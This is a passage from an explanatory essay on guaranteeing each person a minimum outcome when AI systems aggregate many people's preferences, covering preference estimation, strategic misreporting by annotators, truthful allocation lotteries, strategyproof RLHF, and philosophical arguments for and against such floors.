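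In one of the four main tests, human answers to a random fifth of the comparisons raised label accuracy for the worst-served tenth of people from 77 to 82 percent. The same number of well-chosen questions raised it to 88 percent, even with ρ = 1 and equal priorities. Setting ρ to −5 to give these people extra weight added at most 0.3 points in any of the four tests, so they gained mostly because the method found large errors. Doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of people helped that group and hurt the worst-served.

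The researchers then trained language models on the resulting labels. With ρ = −5 and the doubled priority, using a fifth of the human answers produced 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement gained from using all of them. For the worst-served tenth of people, the range was 72 to 105 percent. Both ranges include people whose answers could not have been collected by the method.

These training tests used written personas with synthetic preferences, and the researchers revealed stored labels instead of questioning real people. The method can also miss people whose preferences every model predicts wrongly. If every model assigns a 90 percent probability to an unusual person preferring the first response, and she prefers the second, the estimated error is 0.09 but the real error is 0.81. Because the estimate is low, the method would probably direct its questions elsewhere. Asking everyone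 a few random questions would catch some of these cases.

A system that guarantees each person a minimum outcome should also consider how close each person is to that minimum. The guarantee can hold for someone far above it even if the system estimates her preferences poorly, but for someone close to it, such as Petra, a small error can break the guarantee.

### People who gave no answers

Some people never answer any questions, and others drop out. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 404 of 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions. A system can guess the missing preferences from age, education or location, but *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains why this fails for individuals even when the population estimates are unbiased. In its example, people with the same recorded characteristics eat differently because they differ in tastes,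 cooking skills, allergies and medication, and one person's meals vary from day to day.

Some guarantees need no information about a person's preferences. If everyone has an equal chance of receiving each good, each person gets her proportional share on average, whatever her values are, as long as they are additive. The policy at the center of all possible policies, which Alamdari and colleagues use, is at least as good for anyone as 37 percent of the alternatives, provided her utility has the linear form they assume. Errors in estimating preferences can't break these guarantees, but neither method uses what the system does know about those preferences.

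When one decision binds everyone, it quickly becomes impossible to guarantee a higher minimum outcome to people whose preferences are unknown. Someone the system knows nothing about might dislike any given change from a coin flip, so promising her an outcome no worse than a coin flip rules out every change. The designer then has to assume that her preferences resemble those of people who stated theirs. This assumption is reasonable for most people, but it is wrong for those who stayed silent because their preferences are different.

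### Preferences that adapt to what people get

An accurate estimate of someone's preferences can still be a poor basis for a floor, because people may stop wanting particular things after long deprivation. Suppose Nadia shares three goods with two other people and values them at 8, 2 and 2, so her proportional share is 4, a third of the total. After years of never receiving the first good, she stops hoping for it and values it at 2. Her share falls to 2, and either of the other goods now satisfies it, though that good is worth only half her share by her earlier values. Her claim to the goods would not have changed if she had lowered all three values by the same proportion.

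The system itself can have the same effect. In the example with detail and humor, Petra's welfare was −1 under the model without a floor because she disliked long answers. If months of long answers change her weight on detail from −2 to −1, her welfare under that model rises to zero and the model meets her floor, although its behavior hasn't changed. She may have learned to appreciate detail, in which case nothing is wrong, or she may have given up on getting shorter answers.

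A designer can record people's preferences before they use the system and check the floor against those as well. If a person falls below the floor by her old preferences but not by her new ones, the designer can ask her about the change. Comparing users with similar people who haven't used the system would also help. But a floor tied permanently to old preferences would bind people to views they have sincerely given up. An absolute minimum of food or housing avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

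### Letting people contest the estimate

People are often best placed to notice when an estimate of their own preferences is wrong. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to judge personalized responses and found that their judgments had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, and the paper concludes that, ideally, the user a response is meant for should judge it.

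A right to contest an inferred profile would put this into practice if people were shown something they could assess. Few users could say whether a weight of −2 on detail is correct, but most could say which of two typical answers they prefer. Students in the Course Match experiment likewise left most of the numerical options unused, while the researchers considered the students' choices between whole schedules reliable enough to check the ratings against.

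Asking people to confirm each choice as they make it is probably not enough to catch mistakes. In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each decision in a window before they could continue. They went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases, even on controversial decisions, which they often answered differently in another session. A person has a better chance of noticing a mistake if she later reviews examples of what the system would do for her.

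Even then, the right helps only people who know about it and have time to use it. If the people with the least accurate profiles are also the least likely to complain, a system that waits for complaints will correct the more accurate profiles first. A designer can reduce this bias by inviting people to a review when the estimates of their preferences are uncertain or their estimated outcomes are close to the floor. Each correction should change the outcome, or at least widen the range of preferences for which the floor has to hold. But accepting corrections also lets people exaggerate their preferences.

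## When people misreport their preferences

A floor can reward people for appearing worse served than they are. In the earlier example, Lena weights detail at 3 and humor at 1, while Petra weights them at −2 and 1. Suppose they are the only two users, and the floor is zero, so neither may do worse than under a coin flip. The model can then add detail as long as it also adds enough humor to compensate Petra. If Petra falsely reports a humor weight of 0, the model can't compensate her and has to stop adding detail. The table shows what each of them really gets.

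| Rule | Petra's report | Impact on detail | Impact on humor | Lena | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total with a floor of zero | Honest | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Highest total with a floor of zero | Hides her liking for humor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-min | Honest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-min | Hides her liking for humor | −1/5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Without a floor, the same lie would change nothing, because the model would give detailed and funny answers either way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for MaxMin-RLHF, in which someone gains by claiming to dislike a feature she doesn't care about.

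Petra's lie hurts Lena, but Lena still gets more than her guarantee. An honest person keeps her guarantee whatever others report, so their lies can only reduce what she gets above it. If Lena, like Petra, hides that she likes humor, the system can no longer tell from the data that anyone wants it. It may then flip a coin on every question and leave both with zero, although funny answers would have given each of them 1.

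People do game real systems in this way. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues, who proposed Dominant Resource Fairness for computing clusters, reported that a search company had offered dedicated machines to teams that kept them busy. Some users added infinite loops to their programs to make the machines look busy. This evidence comes from engineers competing for machines, and paid annotators who never use the model they help train have less reason to manipulate it.

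### Dividing goods without chance

A rule is *truthful* if each person always does best by reporting their real values, whatever the others report. Cut and choose is not truthful. Suppose Alice makes the cut and values four goods at 3, 1, 1 and 1. An honest cut separates the good worth 3 from the rest and gives her 3. If she knows Bob wants only one of the other goods, she can put that good in its own bundle. Bob takes it, and she gets the other three goods, worth 5 to her.

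For two people and *m* goods, no truthful rule that hands out every good without using chance can guarantee both people more than 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ of their maximin share. This limit is 20 percent with ten goods and 2 percent with 100. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (2017) derives it by proving that every such rule combines letting people pick from menus that their own reports can't change with swapping fixed bundles when both people gain.

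A very crude rule, in which Alice picks one good and Bob gets the rest, already reaches the limit. However Alice divides the goods into two bundles, one has at most ⌊*m*/2⌋ goods, so her maximin share is at most ⌊*m*/2⌋ times the value of her favorite good. Bob loses only one good, so he keeps at least one whole bundle from his own best division.

### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Lotteries can do much better. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues published a lottery that guarantees everyone at least a sixth of their maximin share in every outcome, for any number of people and goods. It is *truthful in expectation*, meaning no one can raise the average value of what they receive by lying.

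Each of the *n* people nominates her *n* − 1 favorite goods. Her chance of receiving a good is then

1/*n* + (1/*n* if she nominates it) − (number of others who nominate it)/(*n*(*n* − 1))

The first term is a base that everyone gets, the second is a bonus for a person's own nominations, and the third is a penalty for other people's nominations. For each good, people's chances of getting it add up to 1.

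Suppose Dana shares her six goods with two other people, so each of them nominates two.

| Value to Dana | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Dana nominate it? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Others who nominate it | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dana's chance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

On average she receives 8⅓, slightly more than her proportional share of 8. If she gave up on the good that everybody wants and nominated the goods worth 4 and 3 instead, her chance of the good worth 10 would drop to zero and her average would fall to 6.

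The reason is that a nomination always adds exactly 1/*n* to her chance, however popular the good is. If *T* is the set of goods she nominates, her expected value is

*v*(all goods)/*n* + *v*(*T*)/*n* − (total value to her of the others' nominations)/(*n*(*n* − 1))

Her report affects only the middle term, which is largest when she nominates her real favorites.

A lottery that gave everyone an equal chance of every good would also be truthful, since it ignores reports. But it can't guarantee everyone more than 1/*n* of their maximin share in every outcome. Suppose ten people share 19 goods. One person values nine of the goods at 1 each and the other ten at 0.1 each, so her maximin share is 1. The other nine people want only those ten goods. With equal chances, she receives 0.9 of her nine favorites on average, so in some outcomes she gets none of them. In those outcomes, each of the others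 still needs one of the remaining ten goods to get anything they value, which leaves at most one for her, worth 0.1. Under the nomination rule, nobody else nominates her favorites, so her chance of each rises to 0.2. She then receives 1.8 of them on average, which is enough for the lottery to give her at least one every time.

The formula doesn't determine which goods a person receives together, and the system uses this freedom to protect her in every outcome. It first draws a random matching that gives each person at most one of the goods she values at a sixth or more of her truncated proportional share. It then compensates anyone who misses out with goods she values less. Ma and colleagues constrain the matching so that it never takes nearly all of these goods or leaves too many people needing the same ones. This step uses people's full reported values, but it doesn't change each person's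 chance of each good, so it creates no reason to lie.

Honesty is optimal here only for people who care about their average outcome. Someone who would accept a lower average for a safer outcome might still gain by lying. Groups can also gain by coordinating their lies. If Dana is almost indifferent between two goods, she loses very little by nominating the one her friend doesn't want, and the friend can do the same for her.

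### How much honesty costs

*On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) proves upper limits on what lotteries that are truthful in expectation can guarantee. The table compares these limits with the best known guarantees.

| People | Best known truthful lottery | Limit for truthful lotteries | Guarantee if the system knows everyone's values |
|---|---|---|---|
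| 2 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 86% | 92% |
| 10 | 21% | 90% | 78% |
| 100 | 17% | 90% | 78% |
| Sufficiently many | 17% | 90% | Nearly 100% |

Babaioff and colleagues settled the two-person case by finding a lottery that reaches the limit. Their lottery based on rankings also guarantees more than a sixth for groups of four to 31 people, so the September lottery is an improvement only for larger groups.

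The 90 percent limit comes from cases with just five more goods than people. If the system knew how much each person valued each good, it could always give full shares in such cases, so the whole loss is due to incentives. The limit holds even if everyone ranks the goods the same way and the system knows the ranking.

A designer could instead tolerate a small reward for lying. Babaioff and Frosh show that guaranteeing full shares requires tolerating a reward of at least 1/(10*n*) of a person's expected value, or 0.01 percent for 1,000 people. The tolerance needed may be much larger.

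### Voting on each question

When one model serves everyone, the system can prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that settle each question by a separate vote between two responses. The designer chooses how votes translate into probabilities, provided that an extra vote never makes a response less likely and a unanimous vote makes it certain. Majority voting meets both conditions, and so does random dictatorship, which gives each response a probability equal to its share of the vote.

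If a person's utility adds up across questions, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume, nobody can gain by lying under these rules. A person's vote on one question doesn't affect the others, and voting for the response she likes less can only make that response more likely. If Lena and Petra use random dictatorship, their preferences cancel out on detail and agree on humor, so each gets 1, and Petra can't get more by hiding what she likes.

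However, random dictatorship does not guarantee that each person does at least as well as under a coin flip. Someone who disagrees with nine others on everything gets her way a tenth of the time, rather than half.

A simple way to run a random dictatorship is to train a separate model for each person and pick one at random for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if utilities are linear in the model's features, a single set of parameters can give each person the same expected welfare as this lottery, or come as close as the designer likes when the target requires certainty. For example, Lena and Petra should always get the funny answer, but a model that turns scores into probabilities never reaches 100 percent. A score difference of 5 gives the funny answer 99.3 percent of the time.

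If annotators always pick the response they prefer and each supplies the same share of the labels on every question, standard RLHF also works like a random dictatorship on average, so nobody gains by lying.

If annotators sometimes pick the response they like less, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, one of them can gain influence by choosing more consistently than her preferences justify. Suppose she is one of ten and would normally pick response A 73 percent of the time. If she picks A every time, A's share of the pooled choices rises by 2.7 percentage points, and a model that matches those choices produces A that much more often. This is a mild lie, since she does prefer A. If everybody did it, the system would approach a random dictatorship, and the advantage would disappear.

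### When votes waste strong preferences

Ignoring the strength of preferences can greatly reduce total welfare. Suppose nine people slightly prefer serious answers, each with a weight of −1 on humor, and a tenth strongly prefers funny ones, with a weight of 10. Measured relative to a coin flip between the two styles, always giving funny answers produces a total welfare of 1. A random dictatorship gives funny answers only a tenth of the time, for a total of −0.8. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever chance each person has of being picked, for some preferences a random dictatorship loses almost all the achievable welfare.

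The losses were smaller in the four datasets of people's choices. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split.

| Choices about | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
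| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss grows as people disagree more. These figures depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The food data came from only 19 people.

### Strategyproof RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues examine how much damage one dishonest annotator can do when a system estimates each person's preferences and maximizes the average. Suppose ten people each value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. An eleventh doesn't care about A and very slightly prefers B, which uses British spelling. If she claims British spelling is worth 11 to her, B has the higher total, and the model gives everyone B, even though it is worth almost nothing to any of them. This can happen because the system lets one person report a preference stronger than everyone else's combined. Putting all reports on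 the same scale would limit the damage.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, any fully *strategyproof* method, meaning one where nobody can ever gain by lying, can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare. Suppose ten people each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Always giving the second choice produces a total of 9.9, while a random dictatorship, which gives a randomly chosen person's favorite, produces about 1. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which, with three or more possible outcomes, a voting rule without chance can be strategyproof only if one person always decides. For lotteries, the only additional options are rules that always choose between the same two answers, both of which may be bad.

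They avoid this limit by also assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates everyone's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the model that does best by those medians, allowing for estimation error. If three people's weights on humor are −1, 1 and 2, the median is 1. The person at 2 could report 200 without changing the median, although the average would rise from 0.67 to 66.7. She could move the median only by reporting less than 1, which would move it further from her true weight.

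Honesty is always optimal when the weights are exact, but when the weights are estimated, a person can gain a little by lying. The possible gain halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons. In a group ten times as large, each person would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the proven limit on estimation losses the same.

The method achieves high average welfare only if the median is close to the average. If 60 percent of people mildly dislike jokes and 40 percent love them, the median is negative even though the average is positive. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far anyone is from the middle, so it doesn't protect people with unusual preferences. If Rosa is the only one of a hundred users who dislikes jokes, the model will joke at every opportunity, however strongly and honestly she objects.

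## The case for a personal floor, its cost and the objections

Maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities would usually serve Rosa, the one user in a hundred who dislikes jokes, no better than following the median does. Whether she has a claim to something better is a moral question, and most of the arguments about it are older than AI.

### Harsanyi's case for the total

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem gives the most rigorous argument for maximizing total utility. Its premises are that each person's choices between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions (*individual rationality*), that society's choices do too (*social rationality*), that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is (*unanimity*), and that everyone's utility counts equally (*impartiality*).

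Unanimity implies that society's ranking can depend only on the list of people's utilities. The two rationality premises imply that a coin flip between two outcomes lies halfway between them on each person's scale and on society's. A function that always turns midpoints into midpoints must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Impartiality then makes the weights equal, if everyone's utilities are already on a common scale.

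A floor conflicts with these premises even in a two-person case. Suppose Ana and Ben can each have a utility of 5 for certain, or they can flip a coin for a good that gives the winner 10 and the loser 0. Each expects 5 from the flip, so both are indifferent, and by unanimity society should be too. An ex post floor of 4 allows only the certain option, so it conflicts with unanimity. An ex ante floor of 4 allows the coin flip but forbids giving the good outright to either of them. It therefore ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which social rationality rules out.

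Anyone who defends a floor has to reject one of the premises. The economist Peter Diamond rejected social rationality in 1967, because handing the good to Ana denies Ben the fair chance a coin flip would give him. Harsanyi answered that people who decide for others should be at least as rational as people who decide for themselves. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk about randomness in automated decisions, is closer to Diamond's view. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, which a lottery can do by giving stronger claims better odds. A system built on this view has to remember past draws. Otherwise, if flipping a coin is always better than giving Ana the good, the system would keep flipping even after she won.

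A defender of an ex post floor would reject unanimity instead. Ana and Ben may both be indifferent before the flip, but the designer knows that one of them will end up with nothing and can reasonably care about that without knowing which one.

Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which affects impartiality. Utilities derived from lotteries reflect how people feel about risk as well as how much they benefit. Suppose two people would enjoy the morning slot on a shared machine equally. One is indifferent between the morning and a 50 percent chance of all three slots. The other, who is more cautious, is indifferent between the morning and a 65 percent chance of all three. If all three slots are worth 12 to each of them, the morning scores 6 for the first person and 7.8 for the cautious one. The sum would then favor giving her the morning, although she wouldn't enjoy it more than the first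 person would.

### What one person can object to

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats society like a single person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. When the loss and the gain fall on different people, the gain doesn't compensate the person who lost. Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own talents, wealth or values.

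Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment to support the utilitarian rule. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone would maximize her expected utility, which equals the average utility across society. Rawls denied that people behind the veil would have any basis for assigning those chances. They would be choosing once, for their whole lives, and some positions might be unbearable, so they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi thought this absurdly cautious. He argued that someone who followed Rawls's rule in daily life would turn down a good job in another city because the plane there might crash.

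Rawls applied his principle only to a society's main institutions. He also measured people's positions by income, opportunities and other things that almost everyone needs, rather than by how far they get what they prefer. He considered a mixed rule that, much like harm-bounded alignment, maximizes average utility while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. One of his objections was that the rule doesn't specify how high the minimum should be, so people need another principle to set it.

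T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Each objection has to come from one person's standpoint, so people can't combine many small complaints into a large one. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

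Suppose a hundred people share a system with 100 yes/no issues, each worth 1 to whoever gets her way. Ninety-nine people agree on everything and one wants the opposite. Under majority voting, the dissenter loses all 100 issues. If the system gave her one, each of the others would lose only one, so her complaint about majority voting is much stronger than any complaint about this small concession. The same comparison supports further concessions until she has 50 issues, because until then she loses more than anyone else. Scanlon's test doesn't reduce people's reasons to a count of lost issues, so it needn't require an even split. Still, an argument from individual complaints may justify giving her much more than her proportional share of one issue.

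Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough. He imagined ten people who each need five units of medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. Guaranteeing each person an equal share of four units would be easy to check, but all ten would die, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. The example supports a floor, but it also shows the risk of guaranteeing one that the system can't provide for everyone.

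None of these philosophers defends a minimum measured only by a person's own preferences. Their arguments support protecting individuals, but a designer needs further reasons for choosing preferences as the measure.

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's ideas to AI systems that have become part of a society's main institutions. He argues that such systems need a public justification, should support citizens' rights, and should produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. In a later paper, *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling reject two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify the system to those parties. They propose aligning AI with principles that emerge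 from a fair process. People in such a process might well agree on a floor, but they might agree on something else.

### What people choose for a group

Experiments can test what people choose behind something like Rawls's veil. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants, whose choices had real consequences for them. In the game, four players, some in dense fields and some in sparse ones, harvest trees with help from one AI assistant (Google DeepMind, 2023). Participants chose whether the assistant should maximize the group's harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, or help the worst-off players.

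People who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew. Attitudes to risk and politics didn't explain the difference well. The people who didn't know also mentioned fairness more often in their reasons and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. This is some evidence against Harsanyi's account of the veil, since participants seemed to be doing more than insuring themselves against a bad position. But they could choose between only two principles, and neither was a floor. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) also reports the researchers' caution that results might differ for other uses of AI and in other cultures.

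The veil can also lead people toward the option with the larger total benefit. In two studies of ventilator shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who imagined not knowing their own age became more willing to give younger patients priority, since younger patients usually have more years left to live. Older participants, who had opposed this priority, came to support it.

In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020), participants chose one drink for two hotel guests, using numbers that showed how much each guest would enjoy each drink.

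| Drink | Worse-off guest | Better-off guest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The third drink gives the highest total enjoyment, and the second gives the worse-off guest the most enjoyment. Across 20 such problems, concern for the worse-off guest best described people's choices, whether a person or a robot was serving and whether the guests were friends or strangers. When participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, a model fitted to all their choices gave a weight of 0.52 to the worse-off guest's enjoyment and 0.48 to the total. Each version had only 33 to 36 participants, so the exact weights mean little. In further experiments with several drinks in a row, people considered what each guest would get over the whole series, which suggests they would accept a floor that applies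 across many decisions rather than to each one.

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer came closest to testing a floor, in experiments described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Small groups of students had to agree on a rule for distributing income before anyone knew what they would receive. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and very few chose Rawls's rule. The groups that wanted a minimum also had to agree on its level, and they managed to do so even though, as Rawls pointed out, the rule doesn't specify one.

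These results suggest that many people want to protect whoever does worst and also care about the total. The disadvantaged people in the experiments on income, trees and drinks simply had less than others. Participants might be less generous to a person like Rosa, who does badly because she wants something different from everyone else.

### A say over what the AI wants for you

Some writers about very powerful AI think that a floor under outcomes isn't enough. In the LessWrong post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg considers an ordinary person, Steve, and an AI that takes its goals from billions of people. A sufficiently capable AI could find ways around most constraints, so the AI's goals for Steve matter most to him. If everyone sets those goals together, Steve has negligible influence over them.

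Cederborg therefore demands that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. His test case is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everybody else wants Dave to stop being the kind of person who likes it, nobody disagrees about anything else, and nobody has views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but Cederborg's demand requires it to leave him alone, so no AI can always satisfy both the group and the demand.

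Cederborg's demand also differs from a floor in that it would forbid an AI to change Dave unless he agreed. A floor would allow the change as long as the AI compensated him with enough of something else.

A personal floor is harder to apply when a preference concerns more than one person. For example, a wish for quiet at night is partly a wish about the neighbors. Cederborg accepts that some cases are unclear. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he calls each person's influence over preferences about them necessary but "far from sufficient". He suggests exploring ways to provide this influence but doesn't settle on a procedure.

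Sen showed in 1970 that a right to decide even clearly personal matters can leave everyone worse off. In his example, a prude would most like nobody to read a racy novel, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbor read it. The neighbor would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides what he himself reads, only the neighbor reads the book, although both would have preferred that only the prude read it. Letting people trade such rights could avoid this outcome.

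### Private utopias

Vanessa Kosoy's bargaining proposals allow for such trades. As a lower bound on a good future, Kosoy suggests that an AI could build each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants. Groups who agree could share one. Nobody could simulate another existing person without that person's consent.

Kosoy proposes that people bargain in two rounds. The first round treats each person as if everyone else's experiences were already what she wanted, so she gains nothing by interfering in their lives. The result becomes the fallback for the second round, which uses people's real preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a habit worth 1 to themselves and −3 to the other. After the first round, both keep their habits and each is at −2. In the second round, they agree to give them up, and both reach 0. If Bob's habit were very important to him and Alice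 had nothing to offer in exchange, he would keep it.

The main objection is that people's values concern other people. Much of what people want is friendship, respect or standing among real people, which an isolated world of artificial companions may not provide. Some people also care deeply about what happens in worlds they will never see. A utilitarian, for example, might think that billions of private utopias do only a tiny fraction of the good that the same resources could do.

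Kosoy replies that most people care little about what is far away, and that it is better to accept distant things one disapproves of than to let others control one's own life. This is a reasonable answer to someone who dislikes how a stranger lives, but it is much less convincing if the stranger has created new people in order to dominate them, which the proposal allows. Those people would have no floor, because the bargaining includes only people who are alive when the AI starts. Their welfare would count only as far as someone in that group cared about it.

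### Protecting a person's last choice

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that tries to preserve people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without estimating what each person wants. In the simplest case, a person who can bring about any one of *X* outcomes with certainty contributes −1/*X* to the AI's objective, and the AI tries to maximize the sum of these contributions.

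Going from two options to one lowers a person's contribution from −1/2 to −1, a loss of 1/2. Someone else who already has two options adds less than 1/2, however many more she gets. So the AI has no incentive to take away one person's last choice to empower one such person.

The protection is weaker in a larger group, because the contributions add up. If two other people each go from two options to five, their combined gain of 0.6 outweighs the one person's loss of 0.5. A designer can strengthen the protection by replacing 1/*X* with 1/*X*^ξ, where ξ is greater than 1. Setting ξ = 30 would protect one person's last choice from being outweighed by the gains of about a billion others who already have two options. But the rule would depend almost entirely on whoever has the fewest options.

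### What a floor costs

In the example with 99 people against one, the proportional share is one issue. Each issue that goes to the dissenter lowers the total by 98, since 99 people lose 1 and she gains 1.

| Issues decided the dissenter's way | Each of the other 99 gets | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority voting) | 100 | 9,900 | None |
| 1 (proportional share) | 99 | 9,802 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 90 | 8,920 | 9.9% |
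| 50 (leximin) | 50 | 5,000 | 49.5% |

The small loss from guaranteeing the proportional share doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A system can guarantee one person her proportional share on average by deciding everything her way with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise maximizing the total. Each of the others then loses at most 1/*n* of the difference between their own best and worst outcomes. If everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, the total falls by less than 1, the most any one person could gain.

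Protecting people lowers the total more when there are many of them and they want different things. Suppose 50 of the 100 people agree on everything, while on every issue each of the other 50 has a favorite alternative that nobody else likes. The highest possible total is 5,000. Giving each of the 50 dissenters one issue takes half the issues and leaves a total of 2,550, a loss of 49 percent. If a minority of 30 all want the same thing, one issue is enough for all of them and reduces the total by only 0.6 percent.

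A personal floor can reduce total value even more when goods are being divided. Suppose 100 people share 100 goods, and each person's values add up to 100. Ten of them are collectors, who each value a separate set of ten goods at 10 apiece and the rest at 0. The other 90 people value every good at 1. Giving each collector their set produces the highest total, 1,000. But each of the 90 has a maximin share of one good, so guaranteeing them any positive fraction of it means giving each of them a good. The ten goods left are worth at most 100 to the collectors, so the total falls to 190, a loss of 81 percent. With 10,000 people and the same pattern, the loss is 98 percent.

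In examples of this kind, the floor divides the total by about √*n*/2. Barman, Bhaskar and Shah (2020), in *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, proved that if everyone's values add up to the same amount, some division always gives everybody at least half of their maximin share while dividing the highest total by at most a constant times √*n*. If people's values add up to different amounts, the loss can grow in proportion to *n*. For example, if one person values each of 100 goods at 1 and the other 99 people value each at 0.001, the floor reduces the total from 100 to about 1.1.

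In the example with the collectors, the floor lowers the total so much because the division with the highest total gives 90 of the 100 people nothing. Someone who doubts that the collectors' 10s mean ten times as much as the others' 1s has little reason to accept the 81 percent drop as a measure of harm.

Typical losses are also much smaller than the worst case. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested allocation methods on randomly generated cases, by default with five people and 15 goods. Some people's values added up to more than others', so fairness reduced the total more. Even so, maximizing Nash welfare achieved 86 percent of the highest total on average and scored 99 percent on the maximin share. Language models from 2024, asked to divide the goods fairly, reached 92 to 94 percent of the highest total but scored only 18 to 35 percent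 on the maximin share. Asking vaguely for fairness thus led to a slightly higher total but lost most of the protection. In trained language models, too, the loss from a floor grows with its height and with how much people disagree.

### Many small claims against one large one

Suppose that keeping one person above her floor takes one second a day from each of a billion users. Together they lose almost 32 years of time every day. A utilitarian would say that one person's comfort can't be worth that much time, and that the loss is real even though no user loses more than a second a day.

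A proportional share largely avoids this objection, since one person's guarantee never takes more from the others than one person's best outcome is worth. But with a billion users, it guarantees each person almost nothing. The objection applies fully to stronger floors, such as a guarantee that nobody does worse than under a coin flip.

Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, take the middle position that small claims can't add up to outweigh a vastly larger one, but claims close to it in size can. On this view, saving a billion people one second each wouldn't justify denying someone urgent medical care, though many users' enjoyment might justify jokes that one user finds tiresome. The case for a strong floor is therefore better in housing or medicine than in a chatbot's choice of style.

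Utilitarians can also reply that if everyone faced the same small risk of a bad outcome, each person might prefer a higher average without a floor, just as people accept a small risk of a crash whenever they drive. This is a strong argument when the risk really is random, but Rosa's isn't. She already knows that she dislikes jokes, and she will lose out again in every other system that follows majority taste.

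### A person who is very costly to satisfy

Maximizing total utility has its own problem with extreme preferences. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains so much from everything that the utilitarian rule gives him everything. A designer might try to prevent this by rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance across all options, but that would strongly favor someone like Cederborg's Bob, who wants exactly one option and rates all the others equally bad. With *N* options, rescaling puts Bob's favorite about √*N* above the rest. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly, the gap between best and worst is about 3.5. With 10²² options, Bob would outweigh almost 29 billion such people.

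Giving everyone's utilities the same range, from 0 to 1, removes Bob's advantage. A floor set at a fraction of each person's own benchmark is also unaffected by the scale of their utilities. Such a floor can still let one person block gains for everyone else, as Rosa did when the model had to be at least as good for her as a coin flip. The best reply is to limit how much the others can lose to protect any one person, as one version of harm-bounded alignment does.

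Another limit comes from Ronald Dworkin, who argued that people who have cultivated expensive tastes aren't entitled to extra resources to satisfy them. On that view, a system could promise each person an equal share of the resources instead of an equal level of satisfaction. But a system can't tell tastes from needs by preferences alone. A user who needs plain text because she relies on a screen reader may have the same preference scores as one who just finds formatting ugly, and most people would probably give up more to accommodate the first.

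### Wishes to harm others

The numbers in the 99-to-1 example would be the same if the dissenter didn't care about the issues and only wanted to frustrate everyone else. The floor would still give her one issue, and the others would still lose a total of 99.

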